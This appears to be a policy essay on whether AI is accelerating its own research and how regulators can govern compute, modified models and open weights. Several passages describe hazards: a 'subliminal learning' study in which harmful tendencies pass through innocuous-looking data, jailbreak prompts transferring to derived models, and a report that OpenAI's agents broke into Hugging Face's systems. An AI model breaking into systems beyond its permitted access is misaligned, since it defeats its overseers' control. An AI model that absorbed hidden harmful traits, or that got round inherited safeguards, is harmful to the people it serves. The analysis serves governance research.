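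$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $K_{\text{res}}$ is the compute for research, $K_{\text{train}}$ is the compute for training the developer's models, and $x$ is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still predict the full-size result accurately enough. If a thousandth of full size is enough, $x$ is 1,000. A developer that loses half its chips can run as many experiments as before if it halves the size of its models. The field as a whole then runs twice as many experiments, each half as large.

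Halving each developer's compute once does little harm. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute to the power 0.28, so an experiment half as large would show an advantage only 1.2 times smaller. If a hundred times as many developers shared the same compute, the advantage would be 3.6 times smaller, and researchers might overlook it. Halving compute also halves the size of the final training runs. If a leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, this causes a one-time delay of a little over three months in the best model.

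Doubling the number of developers therefore probably changes the pace very little, and whether they share their results matters more. Newcomers also bring money and may push the leaders to spend more. This extra spending speeds up progress if it leads to more chips being built, but while chips are scarce, newcomers mostly get chips that someone else would have used.

### The feedback condition

AI-assisted research could have a much larger effect, provided that better AI systems add research faster than improvements get harder to find.

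Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let $S$ be the total amount of research so far and $A$ the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work each chip supports. Let $r$ be the number of times $A$ doubles when $S$ doubles, so that $A$ is proportional to $S^r$. With twice the efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the rate of research is proportional to $A$:

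$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^r$$

where $k$ is a constant. It follows that each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the previous one. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. If $r$ is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

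To estimate $r$, economists usually compare how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, took about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and 2.4-fold for research staff, which gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 2.51}{\ln 2.36} = 1.07$$

Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, also lists earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues used the history of computer chess, Davidson and Houlden used computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill used vision and language models. The last column below shows the result of applying the equation to each central estimate, assuming the first doubling of research takes six months.

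| Estimate | Based on | Central value of $r$ | Range | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 17 months |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 3.9 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.2 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 17 hours |

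An $r$ slightly above 1 means gradual acceleration, but an $r$ of 1.89 soon implies impossible speeds. No laboratory could double all the research ever done in 17 hours if a single training run takes weeks, so some limit outside the equation would slow progress before it got that fast. Most of the ranges also include values below 1.

The estimate of $r$ depends heavily on the disputed size of past efficiency gains. The often-quoted gain of 22,000 times over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues' gain of 76 times for small models is about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing these growth rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an $r$ of 1.06 and 0.46 respectively. The match is rough because the staff figure is recent. The lower $r$ may be more relevant to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because much of the larger gain appeared only as developers bought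 more compute.

Tadepalli relies mainly on a different measure, the fall in the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on GPQA's science questions. This is closer to the quantity in the equation, which is the cost of running an AI researcher rather than training one. But the estimate comes from the prices of a few open-weight models over a short period. Some of those models may have become cheap through distillation from stronger models, a method that a leading developer can't use to get further ahead.

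### Capability and efficiency

In the equation, enough copies of a weak researcher equal one good researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of compute provides. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks left to people. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI work has to be spread over more tasks.

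Capability is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests. On these assumptions, each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and the next to 8%.

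By this measure, capability is improving 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

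The method behind the capability estimate seems to me the less reliable of the two, since it assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it is long.

An agent that can program for days may still be bad at choosing which problem to work on, a choice that may take a person ten minutes. Tadepalli's model also includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments.

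### Bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times faster, and the other 20% takes as long as before. The project then takes $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$ of the original time, so it goes 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

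| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is 10 times faster | Overall gain if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Speeding up some research tasks can also move the bottleneck to testing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but that more untested hypotheses were piling up. In AI research, testing a hypothesis usually requires computer chips.

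The formula assumes that nobody can work around the slow part. Researchers who are short of chips might make up for it by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this is possible, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies that respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee can probably substitute one for the other, while companies that keep the proportions fixed probably need both.

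The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. When Whitfill and Wu counted plain compute, they found $\sigma = 2.58$, which means that a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. A value above 1 suggests that extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, $\sigma$ was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

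The results differ because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. A unit of compute cost less each year, but an experiment close to the size of the latest model cost more. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues' rules reliably transferred an optimizer's settings from small models to larger ones, but other ideas worked only on small models. If AI systems doing research got better at predicting from small experiments what works in large models, compute would limit progress less.

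Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect $\sigma$, but a ratio that changed over the years could, especially in the version that counts experiments.

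### What Anthropic measured

Companies that use AI to build AI have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in 2026, has the widest range:

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer merges per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
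| Staff members' estimates of their own output | 4 times what they would produce without AI (median of 130 people) | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, about 52-fold in April 2026 | The size of the gain depends on how slow the original code is |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the human had taken a detour |
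| Solving an open problem in AI safety | Agents closed 97% of a performance gap; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |

The speed-up test shows the clearest improvement, because Anthropic gave every model the same task. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. But the task came with a set goal and scoring method, and the company warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training.

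The test of choosing the next step shows newer Claude models improving on older ones, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The judge was also a Claude model.

Staff surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its reliance on estimates that people are bad at making. In METR's own trials, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers. Newer tools seem to speed them up, according to METR, but controlled trials have become less reliable.

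Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code implies researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done. The argument assumes that they used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. Since the amount rose eightfold, people must have found ways to use code in place of other work. Under a standard economic formula, output then rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} = 2.8$.

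This assumes a line of code is still worth as much as before. One commenter suggested that teams may be testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as they used to. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree.

### The pace of progress

None of these figures directly measures how fast the models improve. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out, and published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

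The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

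METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. Epoch AI found that their capabilities were improving two to three times as fast as those of other models. But o1 came out in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so it can't easily explain a further speed-up a year later.

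Staff can get four times as much done on some tasks while the overall gain is about twofold. By Amdahl's law, making five-eighths of the work four times faster makes the whole 1.9 times faster, because the other three-eighths takes as long as before. Anthropic has already run into such a bottleneck, as people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had also been reluctant to give the same number publicly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it said in a public report in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report.

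OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they also had more compute. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

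Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November, a much faster pace than before.

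Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. In Faisal's account, it covers AI systems that help people design models, tune settings, generate data and find bugs, which is much less than a model designing its own successor. The quick release of four models is also weak evidence of faster progress, because they are variants that trade speed against depth in different ways, and a company can choose to release variants close together.

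### Will AI take over the research completely?

Jack Clark estimates about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved, and a 30% chance for 2027. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he bases this forecast mostly on the rapid rise of scores on programming and research benchmarks. He also argues that most AI research is routine engineering, such as scaling things up and fixing what breaks, which models are already good at.

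The AI researcher Herbie Bradley replies that models will probably take over the work of junior researchers but not work that needs higher skills, like creativity or planning a long research program. Past efficiency gains partly support this objection, since most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct came from just two large changes.

Favaro and Clark answer in *When AI builds itself* that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental. They also think that good research judgment may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. This may be true, but the test of next steps is weak evidence for it. Their more cautious argument doesn't depend on models acquiring that judgment. If people only have to choose the direction and AI does everything else, each person can direct far more research than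 before.

Anthropic expects that if research no longer involved people, the availability of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods would determine how fast it went. A fully automated laboratory with $r$ below 1 would still slow down unless it kept getting more chips.

### Who gains from automated research

Automated research could help developers who can't hire enough skilled people, or it could help those with the most chips to run AI researchers on. A simple model shows when each happens. Suppose research output is

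$$R = \sqrt{K \times L}$$

where $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is the amount of research labor. Before automation, people supply $L$. After full automation, it comes from chips, so a developer with ten times the chips also has ten times the labor. Compare a leader with two followers, each of which has a tenth of its compute:

| | Leader's advantage in staff | Leader's advantage in research output before automation | After full automation |
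|---|---|---|---|
| Follower with many skilled people | 3 times | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| Follower with very few | 40 times | 20 times | 10 times |

Automation nearly doubles the leader's advantage over the well-staffed follower but halves its advantage over the one short of staff. The Chinese companies closest to the frontier seem more like the well-staffed follower. They have built models only months behind the best with far less compute, so a lack of skilled people can't be their main problem. Companies or governments that can buy plenty of chips but have trouble hiring researchers would gain the most.

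In the table, everyone's AI researchers are equally good. But a leader can use its best model before anyone else, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. If the leader's AI did twice as much research per chip, its advantage over both followers would rise from ten times to 14 times. Followers can remove much of this difference by renting a leading model once it goes on sale, but then they depend on a competitor for their AI researchers.

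Renting is also expensive at the scale the leaders have reached. The median researcher at OpenAI uses over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is in the range of a junior researcher's salary at DeepSeek. The heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 worth a day, or at least $1.75 million a year. OpenAI itself pays only the cost of the computing.

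Agents can help followers copy, though. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. A small team can therefore check many more published methods than it could before. Agents don't help with methods the leaders keep secret, and copying a method is easier when the paper comes with working code.

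Faster progress also makes a given lag matter more. If the pace doubles, being three months behind means missing as much progress as being six months behind did before.

Leaders may also learn how to organize automated research before others do. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell what that information is, but if it includes instructions like the short documents that doubled Claude's gains in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it would be valuable to a competitor and easy to copy.

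## Which steps of development can be controlled

Governments can influence who builds capable AI at several steps: when developers obtain chips and data centers, when they carry out a large training run, when they publish the weights or sell access through an API, when platforms host published models, and when someone uses a model. A developer who starts from someone else's weights can skip the early steps, so rules on those steps may not apply to them.

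### Chips and large training runs

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery calls the assumptions behind most regulation the "Big Compute" paradigm. If capability comes from enormous training runs, as this paradigm assumes, only a few rich companies can build dangerous models, and they need clusters of chips that are hard to hide. Regulators can then count chips and trace them through a supply chain with few producers. They can also act before a model is trained, because the planned compute gives a rough idea of what it will be able to do.

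A regulator could plausibly find a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP from the developer's purchases and electricity use. On chips like Nvidia's H800, at 25% utilization, such a run takes 11.2 million chip-hours, or about 5,200 chips running for 90 days. A regulator could hardly find a project like that of the Athanor agents, which post-trained a small Qwen model on 32 chips in 104 hours, or about 3,300 chip-hours.

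Better methods also shrink the training run needed for a given capability. The most quoted estimate is that methods improve 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 90-day run that takes 5,200 chips now would take about 130 in four years. At the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, it would take about 1,000. A rule that applies to large clusters therefore covers a new capability for some years, then gradually stops covering it.

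### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act relies on compute in this way. It has rules for providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to belong in the stricter class. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

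According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can be before training starts. They can argue that their model is not among the most advanced, but they must supply the evidence, and promising safeguards does not exempt them. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

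*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

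The number of models to watch is manageable. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, the much lower threshold at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose. Hugging Face, by comparison, hosted 1.86 million models when Laufer and colleagues collected their data.

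What counts towards the $10^{25}$ matters a great deal when developers build on each other's work:

| Included | Not included |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Training of any weights that the developer starts from or merges | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, even data the developer discards | Testing that doesn't improve the model |
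| | Experiments that help only through what people learn from them |

The last exclusion covers most of the search cost. The Commission wrote it eight months before Karpathy released autoresearch and referred to lessons learned "by humans", so it is unclear whether the exclusion also covers experiments from which only an AI agent learns.

### When a modified model counts as new

If a company keeps training its own model, the Commission treats all versions as one model, whose lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro would therefore count as one model. If another company had made the same upgrade, the Commission would have to decide whether that company had become the provider of a new model.

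Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Modifiers who can't find or estimate the original compute use a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP as the threshold if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP otherwise. New providers have to document only their own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the stricter duties apply.

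The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It also says it may change the guidelines as practice develops.

Any line between a modified model and a new one is partly arbitrary. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest comparing the two models' behavior directly, or using compute and similar measures as an easier substitute once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behavior.

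A chain of modifications shows the weakness of limiting each one separately. Suppose company A trains a model with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and releases the weights. Four other companies then improve it in turn, each using $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (about $3.3 million at the prices given earlier).

| Company | Compute added ($10^{24}$ FLOP) | Share of A's compute | Share of the compute in the model it started from | Total ($10^{24}$ FLOP) |
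|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | | | 5.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 30% | 30% | 6.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 30% | 23% | 8.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 30% | 19% | 9.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 30% | 16% | 11.0 |

No company's modification uses one-third of the original model's training compute, whether "the original model" means A's model or the one each company started from. Yet the final model's total training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, because the total includes the compute used to train the inherited weights. The presumption of systemic risk therefore applies to E's model, but by the compute criterion E is not its provider, and A is responsible only for the model it released.

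A single modification may be enough, without a chain. Epoch AI puts the training of DeepSeek V4 Pro at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If that is right, a modification of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 3% of the original, would bring the total to the threshold and cost around $660,000. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so nobody can be sure whether such a model is above or below the threshold.

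The Commission had considered closing this gap. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, reports that the Commission's April 2025 consultation draft also made a modifier a provider if the modification took the combined compute past $10^{25}$ FLOP for the first time, which would have covered E. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this test because it would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up development. The Commission left the test out of the section on modifiers in its July guidelines. It could still decide that E had changed the model significantly, or designate the model itself, but only if it noticed E.

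California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets its compute threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company at the end of a chain of modifications would avoid most of them.

Hacker and Holweg object more fundamentally that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Fine-tuning on a small amount of bad data can make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to that data. They would keep the one-third limit but add a short, structured assessment of what could go wrong, and treat the modifier as a provider if either test raised concern. This would catch more of the dangerous modifications, but it would also require thousands of small developers to judge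 risks that experts find hard to predict.

### Distillation and compute at the time of use

DeepSeek's distilled 32B model shows how much ability a developer can add to a model while staying below the limit. Each pass over the training data took about $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, 1/43 of the lower of the two substitute limits. Generating the data with R1 took perhaps another $3 \times 10^{20}$. Epoch estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, none of which counts towards the distilled model's total. The distilled model gained much of R1's reasoning ability with a few hundredths of a percent of the compute that went into R1.

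Hacker and Holweg think that a model distilled from one above the threshold should count as equally capable unless evidence shows otherwise. That would be too strict for some distilled models, such as DeepSeek's smallest, which scored far below R1 on hard mathematics. The regulator would also need to know which model the developer had distilled from.

Compute that a model uses after release doesn't count toward the European threshold. Kembery cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that better prompting, tools and similar additions can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for under 1% of the cost. On tasks where the gain matches that from ten times the training compute, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP would perform like one at the threshold of $10^{25}$. Users can make these additions themselves, long after the provider has estimated and reported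 the model's compute.

### Kembery's forecast, two years later

In July 2024, Kembery argued that five trends, from small and hidden models to training on scattered computers, were creating a "Proliferation" paradigm alongside Big Compute.

The prediction about smaller models came true within months. GPT-4 took about twice as much training compute as the European threshold, but DeepSeek-V3, which outscored it that December, stayed well below the threshold. The cost of training has probably fallen more slowly than Kembery expected, though. The dissertation cites a projection that the cost of a given capability would fall 1,000-fold in five years, so that by 2029 training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. The cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen at a rate equivalent to only about 100- to 140-fold over five years.

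Open-weight models have spread much as Kembery expected, and reasoning models and agents have made the computing used to run models more important. Decentralized training has not had comparable success. The largest marketplace that Kembery described offered 85 suitable chips, and the developers that have since come closest to the frontier, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are well-funded companies.

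After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that such models may still fall under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines partly support this, because they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it provides to others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. A model used purely for research might not qualify.

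Both of Kembery's paradigms now describe part of the field. The leading developers spend more on compute than ever, so the newest capabilities still appear where regulators can look for them. Some months later, anyone can download the weights of models with similar capabilities, and rules about training runs no longer cover most of the people who modify or use these models. A compute threshold therefore gives regulators some months to prepare before similar capabilities become widely available.

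### Release, access and hosting

Releasing weights is easy to regulate because it is a distinct act by an identifiable developer. In the EU, uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. Providers that use a truly free license are exempt from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. The Kimi K3 license probably wouldn't qualify as truly free, because it requires some businesses to get a separate agreement.

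A company that sells access through an API keeps much more control, because it can monitor requests, block a customer or withdraw a model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The company might remain responsible for the modified model, since the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified it. But an API doesn't prevent distillation. Customers can still collect outputs and train their own models on them, as Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing. Closing an account stops further copying but doesn't recover the outputs already collected.

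Hosting platforms could be a convenient place for control because so many people get their models from one site, but under the Commission's guidelines a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the platform. A platform can remove models, though often too late. Kembery describes GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts, which users downloaded nearly 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down. Users could also move to another platform if one became much stricter.

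### Controlling use

Rules about use don't depend on how the model was built. If a company screens job applicants with AI, a regulator can require the company to test for discrimination, whether the model came from OpenAI or is the fifth in a chain of models, each built from the one before. Hacker and Holweg explain that under the AI Act, a company that uses a general chatbot for such a purpose can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

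These rules have been delayed, however, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will now start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Oversight is simplest when one company controls both the model and the product. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes a 2026 amendment that gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If someone else developed the model, responsibility is divided. Rules about use work best on organizations that can be fined. An additional rule about AI is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, which is already illegal.

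### What derived models carry with them

A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's flaws along with its abilities. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers developed prompts to defeat a base model's safeguards. These prompts worked better against models derived from that base than prompts developed on unrelated models did. A single weakness in a popular base model can therefore affect thousands of descendants. Safeguards are inherited less reliably, because further training can weaken or remove them, even by accident.

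Models can also pick up traits from training data in which no reader would find them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in a similar way.

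The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because two copies of a model store things in the same places, so training one to imitate the other's numbers moves all its weights slightly towards the other's, including those that produce the preference for owls. Inspecting the data is therefore not enough to rule out inherited traits, and it helps to know which models are related.

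Each generation of models comes with less documentation. In the EU, a modifier who becomes a provider has to describe only the modification, and one who stays below the limit for becoming a provider doesn't have to describe even that. In the chain from A to E, only A would have had to document anything, and even A could have skipped the technical file if it used a free license. Ogawa and colleagues point out that naming the parent model on Hugging Face is optional and that nobody verifies the entry.

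### Tracing descent

Researchers have tried to reconstruct family relationships from the models themselves. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and that its descendants partly keep this increase. To compare models $f$ and $m$ on a task $k$, they calculate

$$D_k = \bar{S}_m(k) - \bar{S}_f(k)$$

where $\bar{S}$ is a model's score on the task, meaning the average log probability per token that it gives to the answers in a set of examples. Take three models with these invented scores:

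| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| First | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Second | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Only the code score rises from the first model to the second, as expected if the second is a fine-tune of the first. Both scores rise from the base to the second model, so the base is more likely its grandparent. Scores fall in the opposite direction, which shows which model came earlier. The method scores every possible parent-child pair on such differences and picks the tree with the highest total.

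On 25 small trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% for guessing. This is a strong result for a method that doesn't use the weights. But if mistakes were independent, it would get all three links of a three-step chain right only about 41% of the time. The 74% also depends on having the actual training examples. The researchers assume that the investigator knows the base model and every task used for fine-tuning, that no model in the tree is missing, and that nobody merged any models. These conditions will rarely hold on a public platform where many models' parents are unrecorded.

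*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that image generators can sometimes be traced to their base models using only the pictures they produce. The method averages subtle features over a set of images to get a "fingerprint" for each generator. It matched 551 of 576 sets from lightly modified or merged models to the right base model, but only 1 of 360 sets from models that had been heavily fine-tuned for a particular style. Replacing just the decoder, the part that turns a model's internal representation into a picture, made one model look like a member of another family. Someone could do this to hide a model's origin.

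An investigator who has the weights can run a stricter test. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, take the weights $\theta_P$ of the supposed parent, $\theta_C$ of the child and $\theta_0$ from before the parent's training, and build a third model:

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

This model represents what changed between parent and child. If the child came from the parent, the knowledge it kept and the knowledge in the third model should together match the parent's. The researchers prove only that true descendants must pass the test, so passing doesn't establish descent. The test also requires a trusted authority that can obtain both sets of weights, through a court if necessary. The subtraction is meaningless for a distilled student with a different architecture.

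Tracing can support a license dispute or an investigation when there is already a suspect, but it is not yet reliable enough to enforce a rule like the combined-compute test across a whole platform. Keeping records from the start would be easier. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, though it would mostly contain models whose developers are willing to register them.

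### What cannot be undone

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running and modifying it. Publishing a method is just as permanent. Other controls can still do something at that stage:

| Control | What it can still do after the weights are public |
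|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Limit further large training runs and the number of copies that one user can run |
| Rules for training runs | Apply to the next model |
| API restrictions | Protect newer models that the company has not released |
| Hosting platforms | Make the model harder to find |
| Rules about use | Punish misuse by people and companies within the law's reach |

Anyone deciding whether to release weights therefore has to consider later improvements that nobody can test yet. Kembery compares released models to a high-water mark, because old models remain in circulation while people find new ways to improve them. A model that seems harmless on release day may become dangerous two years later through better fine-tuning, new tools or more compute when it runs.

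Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for setting limits in advance on how much later fine-tuning could change a model's behavior, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The Commission's definition of the most advanced models could make this problem worse, because its threshold rises as the field improves. Hacker and Holweg warn that an older model could drop out of the more strictly regulated class while its risks stay the same or grow. They would prefer a fixed threshold. A moving one could end the provider's duties while other developers were still making the model more capable.

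## Restricting the spread or preparing for it

Because nobody can recall published weights, governments have to act before a release or cope with what follows. Some people want to limit who has dangerous capabilities. Others expect these capabilities to spread anyway and want to build defenses before they do. A third group thinks wide access is the better protection. In the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, people from all three groups argued over whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models.

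### Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

The case for restriction borrows from nuclear nonproliferation, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do openly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It has four premises:

1. Some capabilities, such as designing a pandemic virus, would let a small group do enormous harm.
2. The more people have such a capability, the likelier it is that one of them will use it.
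3. Delay is valuable even if the capability spreads in the end.
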